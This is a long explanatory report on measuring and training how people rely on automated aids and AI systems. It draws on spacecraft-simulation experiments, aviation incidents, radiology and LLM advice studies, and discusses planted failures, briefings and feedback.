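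The discrimination loss can exaggerate what people could realistically have achieved. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows the right answer to every case, because each case is unique and its outcome is already in the data. Their conclusions held when they used a less demanding ideal, which judges by groups of similar cases. A hospital should do the same check, grouping X-rays by features its doctors can see.

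The method is also of little use when the machine is nearly always better than the person. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, an AI system was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even ideal choices between the two would barely have improved on always following the AI. R and R0 are then almost equal, and dividing by the small gap between them can make a trivial loss look very large.

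### Recording what people check

An organisation can record what its operators check, because error counts do not show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer had tried to check it. Manzey and colleagues used a simulation that hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so the computer recorded every check. A hospital could log which views and earlier scans a doctor opens, or use an eye tracker.

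The researchers used these records to calculate a verification score, which was the percentage of the necessary information that the operator looked at when checking a diagnosis. They worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings and others three or four, while the hardest needed two readings and two actions to see how the system responded. A student who opened three of four necessary readings before ordering a repair scored 75%, and opening irrelevant readings as well did not raise the score.

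While the aid was working properly, scores averaged 93.5%, ranging from 97.6% for simple faults to 91.1% for faults that also required actions. People seem to have cut back on checking most where it took the most effort, though not by much.

The score was a poor predictor of who would catch the aid's mistake. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Slowing down may have helped those students catch the mistake, or they may have slowed down because they had already noticed the contradiction. Either way, a rule requiring staff to open every reading would not have helped the 11.

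### When infrequent checking is reasonable

The verification score came out of a dispute about whether researchers had been measuring complacency at all. Earlier experiments had often inferred complacency from missed failures. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere even if she divides her attention perfectly. For example, if the best schedule has her glance at a gauge every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for only four, she will miss 60% of such faults even if she follows the schedule exactly.

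It can also be rational to check reliable automation rarely. Suppose a machine fails in one case in 1,000, an undetected failure takes five hours to repair, and each check takes a minute. Checking all 1,000 cases would take 1,000 minutes and save 300. If the repair took 50 hours, the same checks would save 3,000 minutes. An investigator cannot tell from the miss rate alone which of these situations an operator was in.

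Moray and Inagaki were also concerned about blame. *Complacency*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Managers who call an operator complacent may stop asking why checking was slow, awkward or pointless.

Moray and Inagaki themselves pointed towards the reply, which is to compare checking with a stated standard instead of inferring it from the outcome. Manzey and colleagues did this with their list of necessary readings. They had told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A score below 100% therefore shows that a student departed from the instructions. The departure may still have been reasonable, because fully checking an aid that has been right 18 times running may not be worth the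 effort.

The hospital can also set the standard by calculating it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to where people direct their attention in a flight simulation and calculates the pattern with the lowest total penalty. In that model, the best pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability, and people working with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties by departing from it. This seems to contradict the argument that reliable machines need less checking, but the result depends on the penalties used in the model. The hospital should therefore write down which checks it expects before the test, and work out whether its doctors have time to make them. If they don't, low scores reflect staffing as much as the doctors' performance.

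### Asking people why

An interview can help show whether a doctor who often overrides the software is making appraisal errors or intent errors. It should take place straight after the test, before the doctor learns the results.

The interviewer asks each doctor how many of 100 X-rays she thinks the software reads correctly, and how many she reads correctly alone. Suppose the test has already shown that the true figures are 92 for the software and 85 for the doctor. If she guesses 80 for the software and 90 for herself, her overrides make sense given what she believes, and feedback on her accuracy and the software's might change her behaviour. If she guesses correctly, she knows that the software is generally better, and the interviewer needs to find out why she overrode it.

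She may have had a good reason in a particular case, so the interviewer should go back over individual X-rays with her. Which answer did she think more likely at the time? Did she see the evidence against the answer she chose? Did she know that she could hide the software's marks or ask a colleague? A doctor who did not know about these options has made a recognition error, which neither feedback nor incentives would address. The questions can also distinguish a doctor who noticed contrary evidence and dismissed it from one who looked at it without taking it in, which the verification score cannot do.

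People's explanations of their own behaviour are not wholly reliable. They may invent a reason afterwards, and they have little incentive to tell a supervisor that they knew they should check and didn't bother. The interviewer should therefore be somebody who has no say in their appraisal or pay. The hospital can also test the explanations by showing doctors both records and giving them another batch of X-rays. Doctors who had misjudged the software should then change their choices, while those who keep choosing the worse option are more likely to be making intent errors.

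### Failures that a simple test leaves out

The easiest failure to plant is a single wrong answer from a machine that otherwise works normally, but many real failures are more complicated. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and used aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues summarise the categories Skraaning and Jamieson proposed. Elementary failures are isolated faults in a component. Systemic failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions. The third category is breakdowns of human-automation interaction, and the fourth is slips and misconceptions by people and organisations.

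The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much difference this makes to a test. Its MCAS system pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, in which the aircraft's pitch adjustment moves without the pilots' command. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS when there was no stall. The same fault also caused alarms and false instrument readings, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS began to act.

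A simulator test that included only an unwanted nose-down movement would have measured whether pilots could recognise a known problem and follow a checklist, but not whether they could find that problem among many others. The timing would also have been wrong. The sensor gave false readings from the start of the flight, but their most dangerous effect came later, because MCAS acted only once the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.

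Breakdowns in the interaction between operators and automation are hard to simulate in a test because they can happen when all the equipment is working correctly. For example, an autopilot may have many modes and switch between them automatically under complicated conditions, and pilots can lose track of which one is active. To test for this, the organisation has to recreate the circumstances in which they get confused and see whether they notice.

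At the hospital, an elementary failure might be a crash that leaves every X-ray unmarked. A systemic failure could begin with an update to the X-ray machine that changes the contrast of its images, so the fracture software misses more fractures. A scheduling program then puts the unmarked X-rays at the back of the queue. An interaction breakdown might occur if the software stayed in a mode meant for children's bones and showed this only in a small label. A doctor who easily spots a single planted error might do badly in the last two situations.

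Testers will not think of everything. Van Paassen and colleagues note that designers, too, rely on the scenarios they can imagine. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the loss of cabin pressure made the cockpit door open automatically, as its designers had apparently intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. A list of failure types at least prompts testers to look beyond the obvious. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a response to Skraaning and Jamieson, doubts that such a list directly helps explain how to prevent failures but considers it useful for identifying hazards during testing. The categories describe how failures arise, so testers still have to find out whether staff handle them differently.

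### How much a good result proves

If the doctors catch all 30 planted failures, the hospital still cannot conclude that they would catch nearly all real ones. Even with a true miss rate of 10%, they would have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). As a rule of thumb, after n trials with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true miss rate is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 trials. To bring that limit down to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 planted failures without a miss.

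The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of a miss and that the trials are independent. If ten doctors face three failures each, neither assumption is likely to hold. One of them might miss half of all such failures and still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. Giving one doctor 30 failures in an afternoon would not solve the problem, because after the first few she would be looking out for more. People often handle the first automation failure they meet worse than later ones, which is known as the first-failure effect. Manzey and colleagues therefore gave each student only one wrong diagnosis, after a long run of correct ones. But this design needs many people and provides little information about any one of them.

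Airport security makes up for the shortage of data by adding fake threats to everyday work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as she would to a real threat, and the software then displays a message that the image was fake and records whether she found it. Missing a fake image endangers nobody, and over months a supervisor can collect far more results than a one-day test would provide.

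Counting the fake weapons that screeners find measures how well they search, not how they rely on an automatic detector. To measure reliance, the airport also has to control what the detector marks. It can leave some fake weapons unmarked to test for omission errors, and put false marks on harmless bags to test for commission errors. It also needs results from the same screeners working without the detector. Few hospitals could plant false diagnoses in the care of real patients, so archived cases suit medicine better.

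Frequent planting also changes the behaviour under test. If a detector misses a weapon only once in a very large number of bags, but the airport plants a miss in one of every 50, a screener has much more reason to search unmarked bags. Her results then show how she works when failures are common. This matters less if the planting is permanent, because the airport is then measuring the vigilance it will get. A hospital that plants failures for a week and then stops may measure more care than its staff usually take. It can limit the problem by planting few failures, spreading them over a long period and not announcing when they will come.

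### What accident reports can add

Accident reports are a good source for the list of failures to plant in tests, because they describe experienced people under real pressure, which few experiments do, and include combinations of failures that testers would not have invented. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* reviews such events, beginning with Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet air defences shot down.

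Accident reports are much less useful for working out how often operators go wrong, because they cover only cases where the operator and the automation together failed. If an operator notices that the automation is wrong and corrects it, there is usually no accident and no report. Suppose operators had left the automation unchecked in 80% of an industry's accidents. This would be evidence against leaving it unchecked only if they did so less often on days when nothing went wrong, and accident reports don't cover those days.

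Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used three language models to classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI came into wider use. But nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident in those years, so the rise doesn't show that any given user became more likely to over-rely on it. The classification also covered only over-reliance. If a doctor ignores a correct warning, the records may show only an ordinary misdiagnosis, with no sign that the AI could have helped.

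An organisation can make its records less one-sided by asking staff to report the automation errors they catch as well as those they miss. It can also take a random sample of ordinary cases each month and compare the automation's advice, the operator's decision and the outcome. The sample will contain few failures, but it can show how often staff reject good advice, which accident reports rarely do.

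## Does meeting automation failures in training make people check more?

An organisation can use planted failures to train its operators as well as to test them. The idea is that seeing an aid fail will make people check it more carefully than hearing that it might. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments and found that people did check more, but only for the part of the aid that had failed in training.

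### The AutoCAMS simulation

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep cabin oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits until something breaks, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis and orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right.

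The operator can check the aid by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes, each of which disappears after ten seconds. She must also record one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times. Checking therefore competes with other work, as it did in the flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used in 1993.

The aid's alarm and diagnosis can fail separately. It can give no alarm during a fault, which can lead to an omission error, or give an alarm but name the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error.

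The researchers taught all the participants to find and repair faults by hand, then warned them that the aid could fail and needed checking. Half then practised with an aid that worked perfectly, and half with one that sometimes failed. Any later difference between the groups shows what experiencing failures adds to a warning.

In the first of these experiments, the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. The 24 participants had either experienced these failures or only heard the warning. Those who had experienced them later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though they still skipped some of the readings they needed. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues. But while the alarm was silent, participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses looked at the readings no more often than the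 others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they ran another experiment to test the same idea in the opposite case.

### Each function needs its own failures

This time, Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They analysed results from 23 engineering students. For about half of them, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. To make sure these students noticed, the researchers had them write down every fault they found and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

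The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the alarm was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who missed the second silent failure | 22.2% | 18.2% |
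| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Training with missed alarms made students watch the system more closely between alarms, and far fewer of them missed the first silent failure. It made no detectable difference to how they treated the aid's diagnoses. Checking diagnoses would have helped, since the students who caught the wrong one had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. All the students had also been through two silent failures in the test itself before the wrong diagnosis came, and most still accepted it.

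It is less clear that the extra monitoring helped the students catch the first silent failure, since those who caught it had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. Perhaps the training also taught students what a silent failure looks like, so that they recognised it sooner when they opened the right reading. The groups were too small to show which explanation is correct.

Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function that operators rely on. If a hospital's fracture software can miss fractures or mark healthy bone, its training X-rays should include both errors. If they included only missed fractures, doctors might learn to search unmarked images but continue to accept false marks.

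A later experiment supports the rule. Researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. The automation worked perfectly for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have wrongly learned from the training that an aid that detects a fault can also be trusted to identify it.

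Bahner and colleagues see one benefit in this narrowness, because someone who lost faith in a whole machine after one part failed would reject good advice from the parts that work. But they also cite a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which distrust did spread from one function to another. An organisation that plants failures in one function should therefore check whether its staff start using the others differently.

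The rule is harder to apply to a language model, which may summarise a document, do a calculation and cite sources in a single answer. If people learn about these abilities separately, a trainee who has caught several invented citations may still accept faulty arithmetic. The AutoCAMS results make this plausible, but they come from an aid with two clearly labelled functions, so they are poor evidence of how people divide up a chatbot's abilities.

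### The first failure

Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the first silent failure and 22.2% missed the second, an example of the first-failure effect. Experiencing one failure during the test seems to have had the same effect on these students as the training had on the others.

Operators could learn the same lesson on the job, but the first failure they meet there may cause an accident. It may also take years to appear. If an aid gives one wrong diagnosis in 10,000 and an operator handles 500 a year, she will wait 20 years on average to see one. Planting a failure in training lets her make her first mistake where it does no harm.

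How badly people handle a first failure depends on its type. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had participants work through several trials of a process-control simulation with an aid that performed perfectly. Then the aid unexpectedly gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group worked without an aid throughout. While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. When it failed, people who received no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

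This matches the finding that false alarms cause more trouble than misses in simple alarm systems. If an organisation has time to plant only a few failures, wrong advice probably deserves priority over missing advice. Silent alarms still matter, because an operator waiting for a diagnosis can see that none has arrived, but one whose alarm has failed may not know there is anything to diagnose.

Wickens and colleagues also suggest changing the aid so that it indicates when its confidence is low. Training still has to deal with cases where the aid is wrong despite high confidence.

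### How long the effect lasts

The longest AutoCAMS test of a single failure's effect is the second experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 article. In it, 88 engineering students worked with an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out the repair once the student agreed. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The researchers told all the students to expect a longer session than they got, so that nobody could predict when it would end.

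The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The error rate was much lower after a single early failure. In the longer session, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for those who had not. This difference lasted through all 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours. Chance could easily produce the difference between no errors and the two in the bottom right of the table, so those two are weak evidence that the lesson was wearing off.

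The students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. A manager who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the training had worn off. According to slides published by the US National Academies, trust is easy to measure but often correlates only weakly with how much people depend on a machine.

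In the experiment with a week between training and test, the differences in trust that the training had produced also disappeared during the test session. Neither result covers the months or years over which people settle into a job, a limitation that Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. An organisation can measure how long the effect lasts by planting a few failures one month, three months and six months after training, with different staff each time. It can then repeat the training before the catch rate falls too far.

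### Looking without seeing

Some people check everything and still accept a wrong answer, as 11 students did in the first experiment of the 2012 article. In the missed-alarm experiment, about 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had also opened every reading needed to reject it. These students may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, or looked at the readings without taking them in.

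To tell these apart, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he could give no clear reason for ignoring it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe the same 88 students in *Misuse of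 automation*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compare it to a simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their autopilot's mode but acted as though it were in a different one. Alternatively, a student might have read the nitrogen flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason and later misremembered the value as one that fitted. The timing data from the earlier experiment count against this explanation. People usually slow down when they notice a mismatch, but the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not slowed down over the contradictory readings.

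Teaching staff which readings to open is therefore not enough. If a trainee has practised only with correct diagnoses, every reading she has opened has agreed with the aid, and opening them may have become a formality. Planted failures at least give her practice in finding a reading that disagrees.

A trainer could go further and ask the trainee to say, before opening a reading, what it should show if the diagnosis is right. She would then open it, state the actual value and say whether it matched. A trainee who expects a normal nitrogen flow is less likely to overlook a low one if she has to state the value. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test this exercise, so an organisation that adopts it should compare it with ordinary practice.

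The six students who left out readings may have thought the check unnecessary or too much effort, so experience of automation failure is a better fit for them. A trainer can use the simulation's log to tell which kind of mistake each trainee made, if the trainer also asks what the readings showed.

### Whether exposure causes under-reliance

If people check more because they have seen an aid fail, they may also reject more of its good advice. The AutoCAMS articles report how many students followed wrong diagnoses but not how many rejected right ones, so they don't show whether this happened. In the 88-student experiment, students who had experienced an early failure did not take significantly longer over correct diagnoses than the others, so their extra checking seems to have added little time.

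Meeting failures may also lead people to rely on automation too little. The first failure pushed students' trust slightly below where it had been before they started work. The International Communication Association's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) describes another experiment, in which Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol asked people to forecast the schedules of hospital operating rooms, a task they did not know. After receiving bad advice, participants were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one who had made the same mistake. This suggests that people forgive machines less readily than humans, though avoiding an adviser is under-reliance only if its advice would still have been better than one's own judgement.

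Even a slight increase in how often operators reject correct advice could cancel the benefit. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. If exposure to failure cuts the share of wrong diagnoses that operators follow from 20.4% to 4.5%, as in the 88-student experiment, it prevents about three errors. If they also reject four more of the 980 correct diagnoses and get those cases wrong, the training does more harm than good, assuming all errors are equally serious. The training would still be worthwhile where following a wrong diagnosis could destroy a plant and rejecting a correct one would only cause a delay.

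The rate of failure in training could mislead trainees. The missed-alarm group saw the aid fail on two faults in ten, far more often than any organisation would tolerate in normal use. A trainee who took that as the aid's true record would underrate it, and her under-reliance would be an appraisal error caused by the training. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees that they planted the failures and giving the aid's actual error rate. They should also count how much correct advice trainees reject before and after the training.

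### How far the student results carry

The 80% and 18.2% figures are imprecise because they represent only eight of ten students and two of 11. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 44% to 97% for students who had only heard the warning and from about 2% to 52% for those who had experienced missed alarms. The data support a real difference between the groups, but it could be much smaller than 62 percentage points.

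The finding that missed alarms in training did not make students check diagnoses more is weaker still. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a useful improvement. The broader claim that people learn to check only for the kind of failure they have met has more support, because the experiment with wrong diagnoses found that these did not make people check more for missed alarms, and the later experiment with 45 people pointed the same way.

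The Berlin participants were also paid engineering students who had known the system for only a few days. Manzey and colleagues consider such students fairly similar to real control-room operators, and AutoCAMS is more demanding than most laboratory tasks, but a few hours of practice are a poor substitute for years of working with the same equipment. Experience does not necessarily make people more careful, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article, cites research in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

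*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also describes operators who already had the kind of experience that failure training tries to provide. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as threats. Its operators had noticed that the system was unreliable and that some of its displays were wrong, but they acted on the classifications anyway, and three aircrew died. Operators who doubt a system also need another source to check it against and enough time to do so, which training with planted failures does not provide.

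## Do warnings, practice and feedback change how people rely on automation?

Training with planted failures needs a simulator, or at least a set of cases with known answers, and someone to run the sessions. An organisation might first try cheaper measures, such as giving staff more practice, warning them that the machine makes mistakes or telling them how well it performs. In experiments, extra practice has done little and warnings have had a modest effect on commission errors. Feedback can correct both over-reliance and under-reliance, but it leaves many people's choices unchanged.

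### More practice

In 2001, Indramani Singh and colleagues found that up to 60 minutes of practice did not prevent complacency. In a later experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice on a simulated flight task, then either 30 or 60 minutes with the automation. High, constant reliability still made people worse at detecting malfunctions, and the researchers reported no benefit from the longer practice.

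This makes sense if people miss malfunctions because their attention is on something else. Participants in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task, so they already knew how to spot one. People who spend an hour with a machine that rarely fails mainly learn to expect few failures.

Years of professional experience seem to protect people more, though far from completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and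 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones but not with no suggestion, so they don't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway. The radiologists' experience was also in reading mammograms rather than in using the aid. Skilled readers can check a bad suggestion against their own better judgment of the mammogram, which an hour's practice with the software would not give them.

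### Briefings, prompts and a second crew member

Another experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested three remedies at once: better briefings, on-screen reminders and a second person. Each of the 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 students alone and the rest in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and the students knew it was imperfect.

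One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second was told that they must. The third group was also required to check, and was told that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
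| You must check, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The fullest briefing cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary one, from an average of 3.84 to 2.59. The test statistic that Skitka reports (F = 12.80) looks too large for the published averages and standard deviations, which imply a value nearer 4 if the groups were equal in size. With that lower value, the difference between the fullest and ordinary briefings is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the fullest briefing and the order to check alone (3.31) could be. The experiment therefore supports the fullest briefing over the ordinary one, but it doesn't show how much the explanation of errors added to the order to check.

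None of the briefings had a detectable effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. One possible reason is that a commission error starts with an instruction on the screen, which can remind students of the briefing. To avoid an omission error, they have to keep checking the gauges when nothing prompts them to.

Skitka did not report how many correct instructions the students ignored, so the briefing may also have made some of them too suspicious.

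Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. Because the word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, it didn't show which ones needed checking.

A second crew member made no difference either. If two people each independently miss 31% of unannounced events, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. Yet the pairs did no better than students working alone. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which may have kept them too busy. Social loafing may also have contributed. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Organisations therefore cannot assume that a second person will provide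 an independent check.

In a 2001 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried similar remedies with 48 airline pilots and found no benefit from either the training or the prompts. According to Skitka's report, the study used only two-person crews, with no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show what the second pilot contributed. With only 24 crews, it was also too small to rule out a benefit as large as the students showed. Still, it tested professionals in a realistic simulator, so the result is a reason to doubt that the students' improvement would carry over to a cockpit.

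In an influential 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, Skitka's results support this, since even the best-briefed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a manager could easily take the review's wording to mean that training has no effect, which the same experiment contradicts. In the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and her co-authors state that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The experiments with planted failures, several by Manzey himself, also found that training can reduce errors. A fairer summary is that training reduces some errors in some groups but has not eliminated them in any.

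### Feedback on both records

A briefing about over-reliance does not help people who use a good aid too little. In 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested a remedy for under-reliance in a target-detection experiment where participants could rely on their own performance or on an automated aid that did better. Without feedback or training, 84% of participants rejected the aid. The figure was 55% with feedback on their own errors and the aid's, and 29% with both feedback and scenario training.

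The feedback corrected appraisal errors by showing participants that they had made more mistakes than the aid. The scenario training addressed intent errors, which error counts cannot correct.

If feedback had removed every misjudgement, all of the 55% who still rejected the aid would have been making intent errors. Misjudgement would then account for 29 of the original 84 percentage points, or about a third. This split is a rough guide at best, because some participants may have seen the figures and still misjudged, expecting to do better next time.

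Feedback alone was less effective in the earlier soldier-detection experiments, where well over half the students still relied on their own answers after the aid had clearly outperformed them.

Before an organisation uses scenario training to change how much staff rely on an aid, it also has to measure accurately how well the aid and the staff each perform. If staff learn to favour an aid that does worse than they do, the training will turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

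Feedback also has to measure the person's accuracy and the aid's over enough cases. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 20 cases, the doctor would score higher than the aid about 18% of the time by luck, and the feedback would then strengthen her mistaken belief that she is more accurate than the aid. On 200 cases, the chance is less than 1%.

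### Correct answers after each decision

People can also learn how good an adviser is by finding out the right answer each time it advises them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with large language models. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation was used to measure how much participants had come to rely on it.

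When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%. The researchers had chosen hard questions. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so participants had little chance of recognising bad advice unaided.

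Feedback worked mainly by lowering reliance on bad models. Participants relied heavily on the model at the start and cut back when they saw it fail, rather than slowly gaining confidence in a good one. In the 2007 experiment, however, feedback led more participants to accept a good aid. Feedback can therefore raise or lower reliance, while a general warning to be careful can only lower it.

After four conversations in the first experiment, a model that had been right half the time was not significantly more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. Real products differ much less in accuracy than those two models did, so staff would need feedback on many more cases to learn that one tool is right 95% of the time and another 90%.

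Participants may also have learned how far to trust the source without getting better at judging its arguments. A good record raised reliance about as much when the model gave only a one-line answer as when it held a conversation. The models were generally no more persuasive when arguing for the truth, except with participants who were already very confident. Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss from relying too much or too little overall from the loss from relying in the wrong cases, and this kind of feedback may reduce only the first.

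In many jobs, people learn the correct answer late or not at all. A doctor may discharge a patient and never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. A hospital can make up for this by having doctors practice on archived cases and showing them the confirmed diagnosis as soon as they commit to an answer.

### Teaching people where an AI system fails

To know when to rely on a system, people need to know which kinds of case it handles badly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2022 study by the same team, in which participants looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI system did much better or worse than people. Only half of the participants described these cases accurately. That half performed significantly better than the rest, though they may simply have been more capable.

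In the 2023 work, the researchers had software find the regions and describe them. It began with two sets of data: people's answers without the AI, and their choices about when to use it. The software then searched for groups of similar cases in which people's existing habits cost them accuracy. A group qualified only if it was neither too small nor too large, if the same choice was best for most of its cases, and if changing people's habits there would improve results by a set minimum:

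Gain = errors under present habits − errors if people followed the new rule

Suppose 60 images show traffic lights at night in the rain. The AI is right on 30 of them, and people working alone are right on 42. If people now accept the AI's answer every time, they make 30 errors. A rule to ignore the AI on such images would prevent 12 of those errors, leaving 18. If people already ignored the AI at night, the rule would prevent no errors and would not be worth teaching, however badly the AI performed.

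A language model then described each group in words, using similar cases outside the group to make the description more precise. People learned the resulting rules in a short introductory course, which the researchers call onboarding.

The course raised accuracy by 5.2% in a task of spotting traffic lights in noisy images. All participants, with or without the course, could see general information about how well people and the AI performed, so this improvement was in addition to any effect of that information. The course had no effect in a second task, answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question, without the course, made their results worse.

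The difference may lie in how easily people can recognise the cases. Anyone can see that an image is dark, but the questions a language model gets wrong may have no visible feature in common. This is a guess based on two tasks, but it suggests that an organisation could check, before writing a course, whether a few employees can sort new cases using a description of the weak spot. The organisation would also have to repeat the analysis whenever it changes the AI system, since a rule about an old version's weaknesses could make people reject good advice from a new one.

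### AI literacy courses for doctors

Courses in AI literacy are broader, covering how language models work, how to write requests and how to evaluate the answers. Several recent trials have involved doctors who had taken such a course, but none compared them with untrained doctors, so the trials are better evidence of how trained doctors behave than of what the training did.

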